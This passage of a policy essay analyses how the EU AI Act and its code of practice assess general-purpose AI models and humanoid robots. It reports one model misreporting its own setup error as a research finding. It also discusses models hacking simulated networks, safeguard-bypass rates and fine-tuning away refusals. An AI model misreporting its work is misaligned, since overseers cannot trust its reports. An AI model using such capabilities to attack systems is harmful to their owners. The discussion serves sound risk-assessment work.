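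A provider can also avoid naming any purpose. CEE Legal Matters points out that the concept of intended purpose fits systems such as ChatGPT badly because they have no specific purpose. A developer that advertises "an assistant for everyday tasks" has named no high-risk use, so the 2021 proposal would have required very little of it, however its customers used the system.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the negotiations were under way. A week later the member states' governments agreed on a text that would have extended some high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose, a category that covers nearly all such systems. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for the underlying models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for regulating those models only through codes of conduct. The final compromise gives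 the models their own chapter of the Act and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the result as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but questions whether regulators can enforce it and whether it will keep up with the technology.

The European Commission's questions and answers explain that the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, the definition should rest on the model's key functional characteristics. An assessor can therefore test whether a model qualifies without knowing what people will use it for.

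Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

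### The six steps of the code of practice

The code of practice is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting gives OpenAI's o3 as an example.

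The provider goes through roughly these steps, illustrated here with cyberattacks:

1. Name the severe risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for other systemic risks.
2. Model how the harm would come about. In one scenario, a criminal with little skill directs the model through a hospital's network until it can shut down the patient records.
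3. Test whether the model has the capabilities that the scenario requires, for example by giving it a simulated network to break into. The provider also gathers other evidence, such as past incidents and expert opinion.
4. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with thresholds fixed in advance.
5. Add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. The law firm BCLP lists examples from the code, such as filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving people access in stages.
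6. Report all this to the EU's AI Office before release, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical to set the thresholds before testing. Under the code, they must be measurable and based on capabilities, so a provider can't quietly relax them after announcing a launch date. But each provider chooses how much risk it considers acceptable, so it is up to the AI Office to object if the thresholds were too lenient from the start.

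OpenAI's safety framework, for example, sets a threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not mention a user, an industry or a product, so testers set the same tasks and get the same result whoever the customer is.

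The assessor now starts from a short list of harms instead of a list of uses, and works backwards from each harm to the capabilities needed to cause it. STPA similarly works back from a harm to the commands that could cause it. The method suits harms that require a rare ability, because a model without that ability can't contribute much to them. It doesn't suit harms such as bad medical advice, which require only ordinary abilities. Any chatbot that can discuss medicine can give someone the wrong dose, so every model on the market would have crossed a capability threshold for this harm years ago.

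### What passes to a firm that builds on a model

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model must give the firms that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. The Act leaves most of the assessment of particular uses to those firms. *Recital 100* of the Act adds that a product containing a general-purpose model counts as a general-purpose system if the model enables the product to serve a variety of purposes.

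Suppose a software firm uses a model it has bought to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm must manage the tool's risks, test it, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Like the integrator of a robot cell, the firm knows what its system will be used for and can assess that use.

An employer can take on a provider's duties without building anything. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of that high-risk system. A personnel manager who starts ranking applicants with an ordinary chat assistant could therefore make the employer a provider. The assistant's original provider must cooperate and hand over information, unless it has clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A prohibition in the terms of service therefore releases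 the developer from this duty and leaves the employer with an assessment it may be unable to carry out.

The rule for changing the model itself is looser. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a new general-purpose model if it retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing power. This threshold is a poor measure of danger, because someone who can download a model's weights may need only a tiny fraction of that computing power to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

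In 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also moved the duty to watermark AI-generated content to 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the code's safety chapter appears unchanged since its publication that July. The provider of a model therefore already has to assess whether it could help someone attack a hospital, but an employer who uses it to rank applicants does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027.

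### Simulated networks from April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities, and its 2026 cyberattack results show how long such a finding stays valid. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which a model must take over a simulated company network named The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

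The institute cautioned that the network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result showed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. The institute also warned that undefended networks would soon be too easy a test to distinguish between the best models.

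The AI Security Institute built a series of harder cyber test ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way to break in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's two newest models then solved it the first time the institute tried them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute.

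| Results published | Model | Network | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, a second network | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
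| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so the institute can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The same reasoning applies to a robot's failure-free hours.

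An assessor learns much less from a model's failures than from its successes. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, but within weeks a newer version of the same model had finished it three times. Results also depend on the number of attempts and on how much text, measured in tokens, the model may process in each one. In the April tests, performance was still improving when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A failure therefore shows only that one version of a model couldn't do the task within the attempts and tokens allowed, using the tools the testers gave it. A developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold has to rely on this kind of result.

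Test design also affects how capable a model appears. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. This test left room for a higher score, whereas Zero Energy did not.

The December result also has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasises that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure capability, much as an assessor scores a robot's fall as if its safety function did not exist, but it doesn't measure what the public can do with the released model.

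An assessor has to test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so this isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed. But a developer can't treat a high refusal rate as if it removed the capability, because repeated attempts may still get through.

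### How soon an assessment goes out of date

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also published in May, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even that faster trend.

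BCLP notes that under the code of practice a provider must reassess at least every 12 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 4.7), or almost six, between yearly assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, managed tasks of about 16 minutes. The best models of May 2026 would have managed tasks of less than an hour on the February trend. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks in the set that take an expert more than eight hours.

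By then, the test was nearly useless for measuring further progress. The institute could still compare models only because it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a task length. The estimates for long tasks were also uncertain because they were based on six tasks and timings from few experts.

A yearly schedule is too slow for this kind of capability, and the code requires an earlier reassessment when there is reason to think the last one no longer holds. A model safety framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes a section for estimating when models will reach the next threshold. This helps a developer prepare safeguards in advance, but a forecast based on the February trend would have been wrong within three months. A better rule is to repeat the tests for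 every new version and every large increase in the computing budget, and to record the version and budget with each result.

Other people's risk assessments can also go out of date. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit theirs. A hospital that judged an attack improbable in March because few criminals had the skill may need a new estimate in December, even though its network has not changed.

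### Similar scores, different performance at work

A capability test is useful only if it predicts what happens outside the test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of how capable each model is. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied at the top of that index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for Epoch's employees. Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met it on any task.

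An earlier round in October helps explain the gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A model could not make this mistake on a benchmark that marks only final answers to well-defined questions.

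Benchmarks tend to use questions that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on these tests. Some benchmarks are faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in one batch and judged one sound and three flawed, while the other four had published too little to judge. An overall index also hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points behind it on software.

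Hong's tasks come from one small research organisation, so the 17-point gap shouldn't be taken as a general ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Both rankings can be right, because the order depends on which tasks the testers chose. To know how a model will do at a particular job, someone has to test it on that job, and before release nobody knows which jobs it will be used for.

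A test for a dangerous capability could overstate or understate what a model can do. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The benchmarks may overstate what models can do to real systems, but it is equally possible that the safeguards worked or that attackers were slow to start, so a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the benchmarks are wrong. It would be more worrying if a model looked harmless because the testers had given it poor tools.

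### What people turned out to use chatbots for

Developers can learn how people use their models after release, because conversations pass through the developers' computers. The largest study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), covers the period up to July 2025, when the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users. Other AI models sorted a sample of messages by topic so that the researchers did not have to read them. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming.

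Anthropic's Economic Index, which applies a similar method to Claude, found a very different mix of uses in August 2025. About 36% of conversations involved computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the two studies use different categories and the ChatGPT figures leave out business accounts. But both chatbots could write software and give advice on a difficult boss, so an assessor would not have predicted from their capabilities alone that their users would differ this much.

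These figures are more than a year old, and the mix has probably changed again now that models can work for hours on their own. They also describe what people asked for, not whether it harmed them.

Small percentages can also be misleading when a system has hundreds of millions of users. In the ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, or close to 50 million of the about 2.5 billion sent each day. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a crisis service, and a list of its intended purposes from 2022 would probably not have included crisis support.

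### Whether the everyday harms go unassessed

Critics of the code's procedure mainly object that it concentrates on a few catastrophes and neglects harms that are already happening. A chatbot may make things worse for someone in distress, or a student may come to depend on one for every decision. Neither harm requires a model with a "Critical" capability. The four compulsory risks include harmful manipulation, but a chatbot can give bad advice without manipulating anyone.

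The provider also has to look for systemic risks beyond the four named in the code. When the Commission explained the rules, it mentioned risks to fundamental rights as well as weapons and loss of control, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the search covers only very large-scale risks, and the provider decides what it has found. The code requires fixed thresholds for the four named risks, so a company under time pressure will probably spend most of its effort on those.

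A better reason why catastrophic risks must be assessed first is that a developer can't correct a catastrophe afterwards. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, updating the model a week later won't undo the release. A developer that discovers its chatbot is flattering people into bad decisions can retrain it, and can use usage data to estimate roughly how many people are affected. Testing for every everyday harm before release would also require the endless list of uses that the procedure was meant to avoid.

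This justifies the order of priorities only if someone assesses the everyday harms later. For some uses, the Act gives that job to the firm that builds on the model, although the requirements for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027. Emotional support isn't on the high-risk list. Often no other firm is involved, because the developer offers the chatbot directly to the public, including people who use it to talk about a divorce.

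Only the developer can do this assessment, because it has the records of what people ask. It could commit in advance to assess any sensitive use once, for example, 100,000 people a week rely on the model for it, and to publish the results. By then, however, those people would already have been using the model that way without an assessment.

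## Where the comparison between robots and AI models holds

Makers of humanoid robots and chatbot developers both release products before anyone knows how people will use them, but the same assessment may not suit both. The table compares the two on five points.

| Point | General-purpose robot | General-purpose AI model | Is the likeness real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What bounds the harm | Its mass, strength, speed and reach | Only what people and other systems do with its output | No |
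| Whether a safety function can be separate | Yes for movement, no for the choice of objects | Yes for access and permissions, no for content | Partly |
| Who sees the actual uses | The maker, if the robot sends data back | The developer, if it runs the model itself | Yes |
| How many copies share a flaw | Every robot with the same model, whoever built it | Every copy | Yes |
| Whether a release can be withdrawn | Remotely if connected, otherwise by recall | At once if the developer runs it, never after people download it | Partly |

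A robot's body limits the harm its movements can do. When the 66 kg humanoid falls, it releases about 520 joules whatever software it runs, and it can hit only people within reach. A chatbot has no such limit, because the harm comes through a person or computer system that acts on its output. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK's hardest simulated network for about $168 a run. A thousand attempts would cost about $168,000 and could all run at once.

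A robot's movements are also easier to check than a chatbot's text. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter on the Unitree G1 humanoid that changes unsafe commands before they reach the leg controller. Each command is only three numbers, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A chatbot's text can't be reduced to three numbers that would separate a biology lesson from instructions for making a weapon, so its content filter has to be a learned model with weaknesses of its own.

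An AI model that acts through other software is more like a robot. Its developer can cut it off from the internet, cap its spending or require a person to approve each payment, and a short program can enforce these limits whatever the model outputs. The limits work like a robot's speed monitor and also leave some hazards uncovered. For example, a spending cap doesn't stop a chatbot from recommending the wrong dose.

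For both robots and AI models, whether the maker can see how people use the product depends on where the software runs. Parada describes Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself and needs no internet connection. This helps in a warehouse with poor reception and can protect a family's privacy, but the maker may never learn what people ask the robot to do. The developer of a downloadable language model has the same problem.

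Withdrawing a robot or a model also depends partly on whether its maker is still connected to it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers for everyone at once, but it can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. A robot maker can remotely make connected robots kneel and switch off, and it can recall the others. But someone who relies on the robot to get out of bed would then need other help that morning.

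### Ten thousand robots with one flaw

The similarity between robots and AI models matters most for shared flaws. Rachman and colleagues report that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and they cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. A fleet of 10,000 robots with the same software is therefore plausible. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure each day. For a robot that works 16 hours a day, that failure rate falls within performance level b.

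If the robots fail independently, as they would from worn bearings, the fleet has one dangerous failure a day on average. The chance of exactly k failures on one day is then about e^(−1) ÷ k!, so the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million, or one such day in 25,000 years. A day with a hundred failures is so unlikely that the company can ignore it.

Now suppose the robots never fail independently but run one model with one flaw, and that something triggers the flaw in every home at once on one day in 10,000. The average is still one failure a day. But the fleet would typically go for years without any failures and then have 10,000 on the same day. The chance of such a day within five years is:

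1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(5 × 365) ≈ 17%

Few triggers reach every home at once, although a faulty update or a date that the software mishandles could. Many would reach some homes at about the same time. If a new drain cleaner looks like lemonade to the model and 2% of homes buy it in the first week, 200 robots could make the same mistake that week. Attackers are more worrying, because an instruction that gets past one robot's safeguards will probably work on the others. The same is true of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

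The machinery procedure would give both fleets the same score, because it is based on the danger near one machine and an average failure rate. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf therefore rejects attempts to measure software safety as if software failed at random.

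That is a good argument against using tables of component failure rates for a learned model. It is less convincing against tests in real use, because homes may trigger a flaw at random times even though the flaw itself isn't random. Failure-free hours can therefore show how rarely individual homes trigger a flaw. They are much weaker evidence about triggers that affect all homes at once, because 1,000 robots running on the same uneventful day test that day's shared conditions only once.

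The company can reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages. If an update goes to 300 homes first, and its flaw affects 1% of homes a week, there is a 95% chance that the flaw will appear in at least one of them in the first week. A flaw that affects one home in 10,000 would probably be missed. An advantage of sharing a model is that a single correction can repair the whole fleet, whereas 10,000 worn bearings would have to be repaired one by one.

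### Operating envelopes for AI models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wrote the 2023 paper mainly to propose defining operating envelopes for AI models, as is done for self-driving cars. She argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it, and that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess all their risks. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle.

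Khlaaf's envelope has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise (such as the training data or a sensor), protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. The assessor goes through the combinations, records the hazards, estimates how severe and probable each one is, and adds safeguards until no undesirable risk remains. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers in people who aren't white because the training data represented them poorly. A model meant for many fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

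Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields, 8 broad roles and 19 protected characteristics, which already make 2,584 combinations. That number is manageable, since Guiochet's analyst considered 1,694 deviations in under half a month. The breadth of the fields is a harder problem, because "human health" includes both a pharmacy's opening hours and a dose of insulin, just as "household help" includes both folding towels and carrying hot oil. Khlaaf encourages assessors to refine the categories and leaves estimating probabilities to other research.

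Other work on assurance also starts from a defined scope. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) calls the operational design domain a key to formally specifying AI-based systems, but warns that testers struggle even to define what share of possible situations they have covered. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes its main safety claim only for a system "operating within its defined scope", and such a claim becomes less useful as the scope widens.

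The opposing view is that only capabilities can be assessed, because customers buy a general model so that they can decide later what to use it for. A developer that restricted the model to listed fields would be selling a different product, and the restriction wouldn't stop attackers. Someone who stole a model licensed only for pharmacy advice could still use it to break into a hospital's network, so the developer has to measure that ability whatever the licence permits. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) likewise describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

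Khlaaf could reply that nobody has to sell a product too general to assess. But both sides can be right about different harms. Capability tests suit harms that require a rare ability, whereas the risk of a wrong dose depends more on who is asking and whether a pharmacist checks the answer. A pharmacy can enforce an envelope by requiring customers to log in, blocking some topics and having staff check every dose. The developer of a downloadable model can't enforce any of this. It therefore makes sense to set an envelope for the finished product and run capability tests on the model. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public needs to do both.

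### Capability thresholds for the 66 kg humanoid

Methods for assessing AI models could also be applied to robots. An assessor could set capability thresholds for robots and apply them before anyone has named a task. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Capability | Threshold | The 66 kg humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Releases more than 80 joules in a fall or collision | Crosses it, with 520 joules in a fall |
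| Reach | Can take objects from a shelf 1.5 m high | Crosses it if its arms are in human proportion |
| Tool use | Can cut food or turn on a hob | Depends on its hands and model, so the maker must test it |
| Autonomy | Can work for ten minutes in an unfamiliar home without help | Depends on its model, so the maker must test it |

The thresholds for force and reach separate humanoids from robot vacuum cleaners, but not safer humanoids from more dangerous ones. Even a 30 kg robot would release about 235 joules if its centre of mass fell the same distance. The thresholds also don't distinguish a warehouse from a home, since the robot has the same body in both. A robot too weak to cross the force threshold could still hand a child a cup of bleach. Most household accidents require only ordinary abilities, so capability thresholds can't replace the operating envelope.

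Capability thresholds would be more useful for deciding when someone has to repeat or check an assessment. A downloaded skill for chopping vegetables might not count as a substantial modification under EU law. But the robot would cross the tool-use threshold as soon as it could chop them, regardless of who wrote the skill or what the robot's maker had planned. Regulators could also use force and reach to decide which new robots need assessment by a notified body, without waiting for accident data.

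The maker would have to test tool use and autonomy again after every update. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's planning model can now manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, so new software alone could move a robot past the autonomy threshold. As with AI models, a robot's failure to show a capability in a test would be only weak evidence that it is safe.

### A model from one firm in another firm's robot

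Robots and AI models need a joint assessment when one firm supplies the model and another builds the robot. For example, Gemini Robotics 2 controls Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed robot from Franka. Suppose Apptronik wants to install the smaller On-Device 2, which so far only selected testers can use, in its 66 kg humanoid. Google DeepMind describes some of the evidence behind its robotics models in a model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), and a web page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*.

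| Evidence from the model's maker | What carries over to the humanoid |
|---|---|
| With more training per task, success rose from 7% to 53% on one robot and from 24% to 76% on another | The model can learn new bodies, but the success rate has to be measured again |
| Tests of collisions and quality of movement on particular robots | Very little, because the tests were mainly on standing two-armed robots |
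| The model produces no harmful text, because it outputs only movements | All of it, but it doesn't address injuries |
| Google's robotics models can answer questions about everyday dangers | Some knowledge of danger, but not proof that the robot will act on it |
| The models are designed to stop work when people approach | Nothing that counts towards a performance level |

The model card excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control, so it does not cover the humanoid's falls. The web page describes the feature that stops the robot for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so the humanoid's maker still needs its own stop function.

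The tests of everyday dangers carry over better, because a hot mug is dangerous whichever robot holds it. The first report on these models, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), claims only "some initial assurances" that the safety standards of Google's other models also apply to its robotics models. Sun and colleagues found low refusal rates on a real robot, which is a reason for caution.

The number of physical trials is also small by machinery standards. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked its simulator against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the model and five tasks on a two-armed robot. Even if none of 1,600 pooled trials was dangerous, that would rule out only danger rates above about 3 ÷ 1,600, or 0.19% per task. At that rate, a household that makes 50 requests a day could still have a dangerous event about every 11 days.

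*CLIFT* (2026) adapts the On-Device model to a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The model sets targets for the arms and hands and controls walking speed and direction, while a separate learned controller keeps the robot balanced. Whether the robot falls therefore depends heavily on a component that isn't part of Google's model. The extra training used to adapt the model also changes it, so the robot's maker should repeat even the tests of everyday dangers.

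The G1's model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after carrying out the last one. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would walk 0.8 m in that time. If a toddler stepped in front of it just after a plan began, a faster safety function would have to stop the robot.

Evidence about a model can also go out of date quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version on 10 November, 103 days after Gemini Robotics 2. According to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), the new model should improve dexterity, reliability and learning speed. A robot maker can't assume that the new model will make its own robot safer, so it should secure the right to keep the old version until it has repeated its tests.

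Google DeepMind tells users that it hasn't tested its models on every robot and that safe use is their responsibility. This is reasonable up to a point, because the company can't know how each robot balances or brakes. The supplier of a bare robot arm has similarly limited knowledge of the finished machine, but EU law still requires it to declare which requirements the arm meets. The supplier of a general movement model doesn't have to make such a declaration, because a model isn't partly completed machinery. The robot's maker must declare that the whole machine complies, including a model it may be unable to inspect.

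### What the AI Act still requires of machinery

The AI Act would have given the robot maker some help, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed most of it. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I on 27 July 2026. High-risk AI in Section A products, such as toys, will have to meet the Act's requirements directly. Only a few articles of the Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including the classification rule and a new rule on real-world testing. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

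EUROGIP explains that manufacturers should then need one assessment instead of two. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that workers face two years of uncertainty. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system doesn't recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record that would explain why.

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for toys to the same date, so the move to Section B isn't the only cause of the delay. But the rules for toys already exist, whereas the Commission still has to write the rules for machinery. Until standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are available, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

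Some AI Act duties may not carry over to the machinery rules. Article 25 of the Act requires the supplier of a model and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but left Article 25 off the list of rules that the machinery requirements must reflect. The maker of a toy robot with high-risk AI could therefore have a stronger claim on its model supplier than the maker of a 66 kg humanoid would have on its own. The list also omits Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers about high-risk AI and to assign trained people to oversee it.

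The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models could fill part of the gap, because it requires developers to document their models for firms that build on them. It is unclear whether the chapter covers a model that only moves a robot. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as one sign of a general-purpose model, and On-Device 2 outputs only numbers that specify movements. The model that plans the robot's tasks outputs text, so it is more likely to qualify. The humanoid's maker might therefore be entitled to documentation for the planner but not for the model that controls the arms.

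The new machinery requirements may not cover every humanoid either. AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. If a person detector with a fixed model doesn't count as "self-evolving", the maker may be able to assess the robot without a third party, and the 2028 requirements would not apply. The maker would find it harder to argue that the model choosing a cup is merely for convenience, because the amendment still counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

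The amendment also divides supervision. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise AI systems in machinery, even if one company makes both the model and the robot. Suppose a flaw in one model makes robots from three manufacturers drop hot pans in three countries. Each authority might see only one accident, each with a different brand of robot, so someone would have to notice that all three ran the same model. The model's supplier is best placed to notice this, provided the manufacturers report accidents to it. Their contracts with the supplier should therefore require these reports, and require the supplier to warn every manufacturer when one reports a dangerous failure.
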